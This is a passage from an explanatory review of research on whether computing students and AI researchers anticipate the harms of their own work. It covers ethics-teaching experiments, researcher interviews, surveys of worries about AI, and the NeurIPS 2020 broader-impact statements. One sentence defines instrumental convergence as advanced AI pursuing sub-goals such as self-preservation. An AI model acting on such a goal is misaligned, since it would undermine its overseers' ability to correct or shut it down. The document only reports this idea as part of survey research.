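Some of the dilemmas could show little effect because nearly all the students chose the same option. In one, a developer could either stay late at the office or download data to a personal hard drive and work at home, and 59 of the 63 students chose staying late. The widest gap among students was in a vignette about collecting user data, where 15 of the 29 who had seen the code chose one of the options, compared with 12 of the 34 who had not. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size in groups this small, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of the same size.

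There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. A few minutes with a code of ethics is much less than a course, and the comparison group had also just read a reminder about ethical standards. Participants did not have to notice the problems themselves, because the vignettes described them. This is like telling the student that the people in her photographs had not agreed to be there, then asking whether she would publish anyway. McNamara and colleagues therefore tested only how people decide what to do about a problem they already know about. The decisions were also hypothetical, whereas actually changing her research, the fifth level, would take the student months of work.

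McNamara and colleagues also tested whether people who already knew of a scandal would decide differently, and this result was more encouraging. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the story. None of those 19 had been willing to write the software, but 12 of the other 44 students had.

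McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions when they can connect those decisions to cases in the news. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal. Students who remember it may follow the news more closely or may already have cared more about honesty. Like the media test Hecht and colleagues proposed, teaching through scandals may also do little to help students recognize harms that have not happened yet.

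### An experiment on noticing

Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) came closer to measuring what engineers notice as they work. Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a facial-recognition problem with unfamiliar training data and had them think aloud. Some also received a datasheet, a document describing a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. The engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without.

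Boyd divides the response to an ethical problem into three activities. In recognition, an engineer notices that something may be wrong. In particularisation, she works out details such as who is affected and what she could do. In judgement, she decides what to do. The participants relied heavily on the datasheets for both recognition and particularisation.

A datasheet can help the many researchers who use data they did not collect. An engineer who downloads the student's face dataset as a folder of images cannot tell how the pictures were collected. If she reads in a datasheet that they came from public pages on a photo-sharing site and that nobody asked permission, she can take that into account. A datasheet helps the student only if filling it in makes her think about consent, and by then she may already have copied the photographs.

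Boyd's participants spoke while they worked, so Boyd could record when a concern came up instead of collecting a list at the end, which is an advantage over the Colorado essays. However, the datasheet is still a kind of prompt, and talking to a researcher may make people more reflective than they would be alone. The result fits best at the second level, under more realistic conditions than a class exercise.

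The result is also more about information than learning. The engineers may have noticed more because the datasheet gave them the relevant facts, and they might notice no more than before in their next dataset without one. To find out, a researcher would have to give both groups a second, undocumented dataset some weeks later. But if good documentation reliably draws attention to problems, it may not matter much whether the skill carries over, as long as documentation is available. Researchers can also use such tools when planning a project.

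### After students leave the classroom

The third Toronto study, published in 2024, followed students into work experience in industry or research. According to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, Horton and colleagues examined whether embedded ethics modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, made them better at recognising ethical issues at work, and helped them deal with the situations they met. The results suggest that modules can have these effects, though the team says the questions need further study.

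Recognising a problem at work is closer to the aim of ethics teaching than answering any classroom survey, because nobody at work hands the student a vignette and asks for her concerns. But the researchers relied on students' own accounts of whether a module had helped, and such accounts tend to overstate the teaching's effect. Someone who has learned the vocabulary of ethics may also describe an incident as an ethical issue when a colleague would call it a bad decision. And a student can recognise a problem on a work placement without having the authority to act on it.

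A more direct test would follow doctoral students into their next research project. Researchers could randomly assign some of them to an ethics module and compare both groups' project plans a year later. They would look for decisions that change the research itself, such as asking people for consent. Judges who did not know which students had taken the module could decide whether each plan dealt with the main risks. The study would need many students, because most projects don't raise problems as obvious as those of the face dataset. It would also need records of the ideas students abandoned.

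Even a student who has learned to anticipate harm may have good reasons not to act on it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, points out that ethics courses assume that students who know more about ethics will act more ethically. When the most desirable employers value only technical skill, students learn that critical thinking about ethics is unnecessary or even unhelpful. A doctoral student gets a similar message if her supervisor and reviewers ask only about accuracy. She may remember the lecture on consent and still decide not to start again with new photographs, because she would lose a publication.

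## Do working researchers consider the harms of their own work?

Established researchers face much the same incentives. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Nine worked mainly in AI. Half of the 20 were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so as a regular part of their own work. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

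The researchers mostly thought about consequences when a form required it, such as a grant proposal, an IRB application or a conference's ethics statement, though many considered such statements superficial. Otherwise the subject came up by chance in lab meetings. One doctoral student said that presenting a project to colleagues doesn't necessarily invite them to talk about its consequences.

Do and colleagues conclude that nobody in the group anticipated consequences proactively, which seems slightly too strong. One doctoral student recalled that his adviser had turned down a research idea because people could misuse it, so the adviser had anticipated a harm before any work on the idea began. The participants lacked a procedure that would make this happen reliably.

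Junior researchers and their advisers can each rely on the other to notice harms. Several junior researchers depended on their advisers to catch problems, and one assumed that advisers already knew the likely consequences from their years in the field. Some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared their students. For example, a student working with a face dataset may take her supervisor's silence as approval, while he assumes that she would have raised any problem with consent.

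Another interview is more encouraging about courses. An assistant professor said that a student had used material from an ethics class to point out significant ethical issues he had overlooked in a research project. Although this is only one professor's recollection, it describes a student raising concerns about real research, apparently without a prompt, and the classroom studies have little evidence of that.

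### No method and little time

Do and colleagues identify two main barriers. The first is that researchers have no established method for anticipating consequences. Participants did not know when to look for problems, which outside experts to consult or how much testing was enough before a public release. They wanted guidelines, examples of papers that had done this well and a collection of past mistakes. Many also wanted collaborators with more varied backgrounds, who might notice problems they would miss.

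Some tools do exist, including the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech, which help product designers think about how a technology might affect society, but none of the participants reported using them. Do and colleagues point out that such tools often suit companies better than research projects and take a lot of time. But researchers who expected some reward for this work might have adapted the cards or made their own, so the lack of a method may partly result from the second barrier.

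The pressure to publish quickly is a barrier to considering harms. A machine-learning professor described the temptation as "I don't want to stop and think", because he wanted to get to the results. An associate professor in human-computer interaction said that researchers in AI and machine learning can start a project and finish writing the paper within three months. A student on that schedule could copy a million photographs but would not have time to ask a million people for permission.

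A checklist would help with the first barrier but make the second slightly worse, because it adds a task before the deadline. Do and colleagues therefore also propose that conferences accept reports on how a team changed or cancelled a project after discovering a harmful effect, so that researchers who take time to consider harms can still publish.

The email inviting researchers to the interviews named the topic, so those who did not take part may do even less to consider harms. Twenty interviews can show how people reason, but not how common each view is.

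### What researchers did when harm came to light

Eighteen of the 20 had seen their work have unintended consequences after testing or release, and 13 described how this affected their later decisions. Three ended a project or gave up an idea, three adjusted a current project, three found a new research direction and five sought expert help (one person did two of these). Many of these were changes to the research itself, the fifth level, but they came after something had gone wrong.

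One doctoral student changed research topics after Reddit commenters on a video of her project raised something she had not thought about. Another released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. She spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually issued a public disclaimer.

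Two participants discovered consequences of their work only after publishing. They wanted to warn readers of the original papers, but found they would have to retract the paper or add substantial new research to it. Neither managed to share the warning this way, so other laboratories could repeat the mistake. This is one reason participants who searched earlier papers for problems often found nothing.

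### Worries about AI in general

Surveys reach far more researchers than interviews do, but most of their questions are about AI as a whole. In a new survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). In a much smaller survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk (cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

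For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more within five years if organisations carried on as before. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A doctoral student with a face dataset could therefore agree with every rating and still think that other people are responsible for addressing the risks.

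O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In June 2024, they emailed 99,516 randomly selected AI preprint authors. By late July, 7,595 had started the survey, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6%. Only 5,318, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260. Their answers predate the last two years of progress in AI.

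Most respondents were optimistic, and only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", they most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter named some form of bad, excessive or careless use. O'Donovan and colleagues observe that respondents who answer this way treat the technology and its creators as neutral and see the problem as how people use it. Yet two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

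Only 3.4% named existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. An earlier survey appears to conflict with this result. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

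The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry most about fake news, which she sees every day. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. All five categories together come to at most 12%, about the same share as named malicious use.

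O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, reports ignoring an invitation to take part and suspects that junior people and those keen to have their voices heard are more likely to answer. The same could be true of the London survey, which about 95% of those invited did not complete. AI Impacts, which ran the earlier survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

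### The missing question about one's own project

None of these surveys reports how many respondents had considered the harms of their own latest project, so the best evidence is still Do and colleagues' 20 interviews. Answers about AI in general are weak evidence of what researchers consider in their own work. In the London survey, 47% of university researchers said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. The student could sincerely agree and still copy a million photographs, because the question was about companies. She could also want the creators of AI systems to be held responsible but not see herself as one of them, because she is only publishing a dataset.

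Good intentions can make researchers less likely to consider how their own work might cause harm. Several participants in Do and colleagues' study thought that research meant to benefit society needed less scrutiny. A professor of language processing said it made little sense for her to worry about negative consequences, because her research was designed to reduce an existing problem. Similarly, a student who hopes her software will help find missing children may find it harder to imagine a stalker using it.

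*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, observes that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". According to the essay, one reason academics are reluctant to speculate is that earlier generations promised too much and damaged the field's reputation in the periods known as AI winters, after which researchers learned to value rigorous results over predictions. That habit is good for reporting results, but anticipating harm requires some speculation about what might happen next.

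A more useful survey would ask researchers to name their latest paper, describe the most serious harm it could contribute to, and say what they changed as a result. Respondents might exaggerate the changes, but the survey team could check some answers against the papers, data and code.

### Knowing the concepts and spotting the risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came a little closer to asking about researchers' own duties. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (10%) answered. Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which suggests that people can think researchers should be concerned without being very concerned themselves.

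Field also tested familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise AI on tasks that are hard for them to check. For instrumental convergence it was 63%. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (The abstract gives a figure for this concept that conflicts with the detailed results.)

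The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining these concepts. That may help, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and their answers alone would strengthen the correlation between knowledge and concern.

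Researchers' unfamiliarity with safety terms is weak evidence that they lack foresight. In the same survey, 41% of respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, an established machine-learning technique. The student can realise that someone could use her photographs to track down a former partner without knowing any of the safety terms.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, compared students' concern about named risks with their reactions to technologies whose risks nobody had pointed out. They analysed responses from 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing or data programmes at one private US university. Respondents first rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They then read ten descriptions of AI applications, such as a home assistant that learns its user's habits, and rated how risky each one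 seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. (The text also gives 3.10 for the applications, but the ten individual ratings average 2.98.) Concern about privacy and data security averaged 3.98, compared with 3.14 for the home assistant. The difference between concern about bias and concern about a tool for ranking job applicants was not statistically significant.

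Yu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of named risks does not fully carry over to realistic cases. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone can reasonably worry less about privacy with one household device than across all of AI, and a lower score for the device may reflect that.

The results for public surveillance are harder to explain this way, because the groups of students reversed their order:

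| Students | Concern about misuse, named | Risk seen in public surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (48) | 4.33 | 2.88 |
| Data science and analytics (68) | 4.03 | 2.63 |
| Other fields (23) | 3.30 | 3.74 |

The technical students were more worried about misuse in the abstract but saw less risk in a surveillance system. They were also more willing to adopt the technology across the ten applications. Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity gives technical students a sense of control and makes them less sensitive to harm. Another possible explanation is that they know more about what such systems can and cannot do. The third group is small and joined through friends who passed on the link, so the contrast needs a larger study. If the contrast holds up, technical training may teach people to name harms without making them better at recognising those harms in something they would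 like to build.

### Knowing about a harm without the power to stop it

Researchers who recognise a harm may feel unable to act on it. One participant in Do and colleagues' study said that a computer vision project he had worked on eventually made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. He had not foreseen this, but he had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". With a better method of anticipating harms, he would have known earlier, but he would still have needed another source of funding to act on what he knew.

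Do and colleagues also cite Rob Kling's work on how the balance of power between programmers and their employers can prevent discussion of ethical problems. In another study they cite, contributors to open-source deepfake software, which puts one person's face or voice into fabricated recordings, felt unable to control how others used it. Their position differs from that of programmers who could act if their employers allowed it. The contributors could have refused to release the code, but they can do little once it is published.

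Senior people in industry describe competition as a third constraint. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, who presumably has more influence over research than almost anyone.

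The statement is a petition, so we can't infer from it what share of employees agree. It also doesn't prove that the signatories are powerless, since people may blame competition for choices they would make anyway. But the signatories had anticipated a serious harm from their own industry's work, and they asked for outside coordination instead of announcing that they would stop.

The London survey offers similar evidence. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues started from the hypothesis that researchers can influence the direction of AI, but they acknowledge that private capital and national security may matter more. A university researcher usually has more freedom to drop a project than an engineer with a manager, though a doctoral student who depends on her supervisor's grant may have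 little.

### Is theoretical work exempt?

Some researchers say the question of harm does not apply to their work because it is theoretical and has no foreseeable application. The 2020 NeurIPS requirement made some allowance for very theoretical papers.

The argument is convincing for some results. Suppose a mathematician proves that a standard training method reaches a good solution slightly faster than anyone had shown before. The proof might eventually help everyone who trains a model, including hospitals, advertisers and criminals. Any paragraph she wrote about harm would fit thousands of other papers just as well, and writing it would give her no reason to change the proof.

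Suppose a colleague proves that software can reliably identify a person from three photographs instead of thirty. The paper contains no data or code, but the result would obviously help someone who has only a few pictures of the person he wants to find. Calling the result "theoretical" describes how it was reached, and is a poor guide to how far it is from being used. It would be better to ask whether a result makes a particular use easier, and who would want that.

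Researchers may not be good judges of whether their own work could cause harm. In their study, Do and colleagues deliberately chose people whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Many still thought their research was at too early a stage to cause much harm, and none could say at what stage it would need closer attention. The doctoral student whose demonstration attracted a million hostile inputs had made a similar mistake. The study excluded theorists, so it can't show how often they misjudge their own work, but it gives a reason to have someone else check a claim of exemption.

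One participant offered a more specific defence, that anyone who wanted to generate fake news on a large scale probably wouldn't have used his laboratory's model. He may well have been right, since a weaker tool adds little when better ones are available. But the argument can't apply to every laboratory, because one of them has the best model. It also doesn't cover a new idea that others could add to a stronger system.

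A theorist can also reply that the people who build on a theorem should consider its harms, since they will know the application. This is sensible when the application is still unknown, but it works only if those people consider the harms. Nearly all the participants in Do and colleagues' study, who were applied researchers, also left the problem to future work.

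## What did authors write when NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020?

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors, even theorists, to write about the wider effects their work might have, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They had to cover both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked.

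VentureBeat reported the plan on 24 February 2020 in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, and full papers were due on 5 June. Many authors had probably chosen their question and data before they heard of the rule, so it came too late to influence their projects much, though it could still affect what they wrote about them.

### When authors could write "not applicable"

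In NeurIPS's *FAQ for Authors* (2020), the chairs allowed authors to write that a discussion of impacts was "not applicable" if the work was very theoretical or so general that the authors foresaw no particular application.

The second exemption is odd, because a general method often has the most uses. A faster way to train image-recognition software could help a hospital, a shop or a secret police force. An author who has not thought about any of these uses can truthfully say that she foresees no particular application.

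The chairs also supplied model sentences. A theorist could write "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Other authors could use a template with blanks for a positive impact, a negative impact and the result of a failure. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to develop boilerplate over time, but the chairs provided some in the first year. They also linked to longer guidance, including advice from Hecht and a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

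### Whether NeurIPS could reject a paper for its ethics

The chairs appear to have given two answers on whether they could reject a paper on ethical grounds. In the call for papers, they wrote that they might reject a submission for ethical reasons regardless of its scientific quality. Their examples were methods, applications or data that reinforce unfair bias or have "a primary purpose of harm or injury". In the FAQ, they answered "No" when asked whether they could reject a submission solely on the basis of the Broader Impact section. That answer covered only the section, so a paper could still be rejected on ethical grounds alone.

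The call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper because of the research itself, but the FAQ ruled out rejecting one just because its impact statement was poor. If the student had submitted her face dataset that June, NeurIPS could have rejected it because nobody in the photographs had consented, even if her statement was excellent.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (question 11) and whether the submission raised ethical concerns (question 12). Reviewers were told to keep their rating independent of their answer to question 12. If the area chair shared a concern, the paper would go to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

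NeurIPS used this power. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the chairs forwarded flagged papers only if they also had strong technical reviews, which left 13 papers. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). It rejected four of the 13, apparently on ethical grounds, since their technical reviews were strong. It accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets.

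These conditions slightly qualify the answer in the FAQ, because an author who refused to revise her statement would presumably have lost her place at the conference. But her paper would have been given a condition only because someone had raised a concern about the research.

### How much authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The organisers' FAQ directed authors to a 191-word example, so many authors may have roughly matched its length.

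Ashurst and colleagues also counted how many authors had opted out. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. They classed 185 statements, or 10% of the total, as opt-outs.

Some of the short statements were hard to classify. One set of authors suggested that the requirement did not apply to them but then mentioned real-world applications. Others wrote only that their method "brings risk". Ashurst and colleagues found 74 ambiguous cases and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The opt-out share would have been 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11% if they had counted all of them, so these decisions matter little.

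The 60-word threshold could matter more. An author who used 80 words to explain that her theorem had no consequences for society would count as having taken part, so the 10% is best read as the share of authors who declined briefly. The share who discussed no consequences for society must be higher, since some wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

Opting out was much more common in some subjects than in others:

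| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Theory and optimisation made up 17% of the papers but about 43% of the opt-outs. NeurIPS had told authors of very theoretical work that they need not write a statement, yet three quarters of the theory papers included one of some kind. Either many theorists thought their work had consequences worth discussing, or they thought it safer to write something.

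Among applied papers, statements averaged 265 words for health and 223 for language processing, excluding one very long statement. Computer vision averaged only 166, slightly less than the conference as a whole, which is surprising for the field that produces face recognition. But in the published version of their study, Ashurst and colleagues note that length does not indicate a statement's content or quality. A vision researcher who names one serious misuse in 50 words has anticipated more harm than one who writes a page about the benefits of automation.

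Length can also reflect how easily authors write in English. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest language as one possible reason for the difference, along with different attitudes to ethics and the influence of American companies' ethics codes.

### Why word counts are a poor measure of tone

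Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in each statement to find out whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and left out negated words. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6 per statement.

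Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy. An author who writes that her method could be used in healthcare probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence may contain no positive words. A count of "negative" and its synonyms would miss "A stalker could use this dataset to find a former partner", which describes a serious harm, but would include "Any negative effects will be easy to manage", which dismisses the problem. "Positive" and "negative" also have technical uses in machine learning, as in "false positive" and "false negative", which may add to the counts.

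Even a perfect count of the words spent on benefits and harms would not show whether authors were playing down harms, because the right balance depends on the research. A paper on detecting tumours may deserve more words on benefits than on harms, while a paper on identifying strangers from photographs may deserve fewer. Someone would have to judge each statement against the research it describes.

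A better reason to suspect a bias towards benefits comes from a thematic analysis of 300 statements, in which Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read each one and grouped what the authors had written into themes. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nanayakkara's team found that some authors left out negative impacts, some stated that there were none and some mentioned them only briefly.

Part of the reason may be that authors misunderstood the task. The US National Science Foundation also judges grant proposals on their "broader impacts", and it mostly asks applicants to describe benefits. An author used to writing such proposals could easily have written the same kind of paragraph for NeurIPS.

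### Which impacts authors described

In the sample of 300, the most common areas of impact were these:

| Area | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |

These are mostly concerns that machine-learning researchers already knew well. Robustness and interpretability are research topics, and the syllabus audits found that bias and privacy are common subjects in technical courses. Authors seem to have turned first to harms that their field had already made into technical problems. Work and employment came last, though they affect far more people than interpretability does.

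Ashurst and colleagues counted words in all 1,898 statements, and the counts show a similar pattern. "Privacy" occurred 403 times, "bias" or "biases" 641 times and "safety" 202 times. "Surveillance" occurred 79 times, so at most 4% of the statements used the word. That looks low for a conference with 96 accepted papers on computer vision alone, although authors could have described surveillance in other words.

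Nanayakkara and colleagues also identified specificity and uncertainty as themes in how authors expressed consequences, both of which matter for judging foresight. The student could write that face recognition "may raise privacy concerns", which is true of every paper on the subject and makes no specific claim. Or she could write that someone with a few photographs of a woman could find an account she keeps under another name. The second sentence identifies a victim and a method, so a reader could check whether the harm is plausible and think about how to prevent it.

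Uncertain language is harder to judge. Nobody knows exactly how people will use a new method, so it is often honest to write "may" or "could". But an author who lists many harms that "may" occur can never be wrong, and readers learn little about which ones worry her. It would help if she said which harm she considered most likely and why.

The last group of themes in the analysis covered authors' recommendations for reducing harm. Whom a recommendation addresses matters a great deal. The student asks nothing of herself if she calls on lawmakers to regulate face recognition, but others can check whether she keeps a promise to restrict access to her photographs. Her call for regulation could still be sensible, since she cannot stop a company from collecting its own photographs.

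Authors interpreted the task differently. Ashurst and colleagues found that some discussed only benefits, some discussed only effects on their technical field, and others wrote about reproducibility. Some considered only impacts that their paper newly introduced, and some considered only immediate impacts, for example those within the next six months. Under a six-month limit, the student could honestly leave out the stalker if she thought it would take a year to turn her dataset into a usable tool.

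In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford wrote about the requirement while it was new and stressed that projecting risks, failures and harms is difficult. The 2020 statements support this, but they also suggest that the instructions made the task harder than necessary by leaving authors to guess how far ahead to look.

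### The longest statement and the shortest

The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest had 4,337 words in 150 sentences and was in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

According to Ashurst and colleagues, the GPT-3 statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The authors chose their subjects well, since all three are still central to arguments about language models. But fairness and energy use were already familiar concerns in 2020. About a quarter of the authors in Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample discussed bias, and a tenth discussed the environment. On those two subjects, OpenAI's researchers mainly examined known problems in a particular model. That is useful, and more than most authors did, but it is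 better evidence of thorough analysis than of an ability to foresee new harms.

Misuse is a better test of foresight because it depends on what other people decide to do. Scoring the statement fairly would mean comparing the misuses it named, and how likely the authors thought each one was, with what people later did with such models. It would also mean counting the important misuses it missed. This test would be much harder to apply to the average statement, which covered benefits and harms together in seven sentences.

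The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, some of whom worked mainly on these ethical questions. Its contributions section credits people for work on fairness, threats and the impact statement. This division of labour addresses lack of time and lack of expertise, two of the barriers that Do and colleagues heard about in their interviews. A doctoral student working only with her supervisor would need to find a collaborator to do the same.

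The two-word statement may have suited its paper just as well, if that paper was a proof with no particular foreseeable use. Readers can't tell from either statement alone whether thinking about harm changed what the authors did.

### What authors thought of the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. They distributed the anonymous survey through research channels and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Each submitter accounts for almost three percentage points in any result for that group.

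Most submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and without outside help. Almost half said it was not challenging. Predicting how people will use a new technology is difficult, so this answer suggests that many attempted something easier.

The submitters had little reason to do more. Hecht and colleagues' proposal relied on authors expecting reviewers to insist on a serious discussion of harm. But in this small sample, more than three quarters of submitters believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on their statements still had their papers accepted.

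Hardly anyone knew the standard, but 43% were confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence of the statements' quality.

Some respondents were scathing, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers. Some felt unqualified to assess how their work affects society. Some supporters of the requirement valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 56% disagreed.

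When asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements. That is a reasonable request for a new task, but one respondent expected the statements to become a formality because authors could look to earlier papers for "inspiration". Examples that show several ways of reasoning about harm would help more than examples with sentences to copy.

NeurIPS also ran its own survey of authors. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, read the responses and drew on a workshop about broader impacts, similar efforts elsewhere and conversations with researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They gave no figures, so readers cannot tell how many authors held this view or how much of the conclusion came from the survey. Their conclusion about guidance agrees with Abuhamad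 and Rheault's results. The chairs responded by replacing the separate statement with a paper checklist.

### Predicted effects and actual results

Prunkl and colleagues listed four possible benefits of the requirement and six possible harms. Not all of these were strictly predictions, because their paper dates from February 2021, when the statements were already public, and they mention referees who had complained on social media about poor ones. The list is still useful for checking the results.

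| Possible effect | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Researchers anticipate impacts | They named harms, mostly familiar ones |
| People act on what researchers anticipate | None |
| Authors reflect, and awareness grows | 90% made some attempt, and some valued it |
| Researchers see where they agree and work with other fields | Common concerns are visible, and a few authors had help |
| Statements are of poor quality | Many were short, and some left out harms |
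| The exercise trivialises ethics | Most surveyed authors spent under two hours |
| Researchers come to resent the task | Some did |
| Readers and authors feel falsely secure | None |
| The rule sends unintended messages | Little direct evidence |
| The research community becomes polarised | Opinions differed, but nobody measured polarisation |

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of reflection than it appears. Ashurst and colleagues treat an attempt at a statement as a sign that the authors took the opportunity to reflect. But an author could fill in the frame from the FAQ, pass the 60-word threshold within minutes and give the matter no more thought. The survey comments are better evidence, but they come from very few people.

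There is also little evidence that the exercise trivialised ethics. An author may write a short statement out of contempt for the task, or because a short one suits a theoretical paper. And an author who spent an hour on the statement might otherwise have spent no time considering ethics, in which case the requirement made her take it more seriously.

The most important missing evidence is whether anyone acted on the harms that researchers anticipated. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that researchers who anticipated a harm would look for ways to reduce it or change the direction of their work, and that policymakers would gain time to respond. In the longer run, a generation of researchers might get used to thinking about impacts and choose their projects accordingly. A statement attached to a finished paper would not show whether any of this happened.

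### What the 2020 statements cannot show

The requirement almost certainly led authors to write more about society, since nine in ten attempted a section that had not existed the year before. It is less clear whether they identified more harms as a result. Some researchers already mentioned harms in their introductions or conclusions before 2020, and some may have moved a paragraph from the conclusion to the new section. Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the statements with earlier NeurIPS papers.

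Researchers could have compared 2019 and 2020 papers on similar subjects by removing the headings and asking judges to list the harms each paper identified. Changes in press coverage between the two years could still have affected the result, but the comparison would have been more informative than the statements alone.

The analysis also covers only accepted papers, about a fifth of the submissions. It therefore leaves out the four papers that NeurIPS rejected after ethics review. Their impact statements might show whether the researchers failed to notice the problem or described it and submitted the paper anyway. Better training in foresight could help only in the first case.

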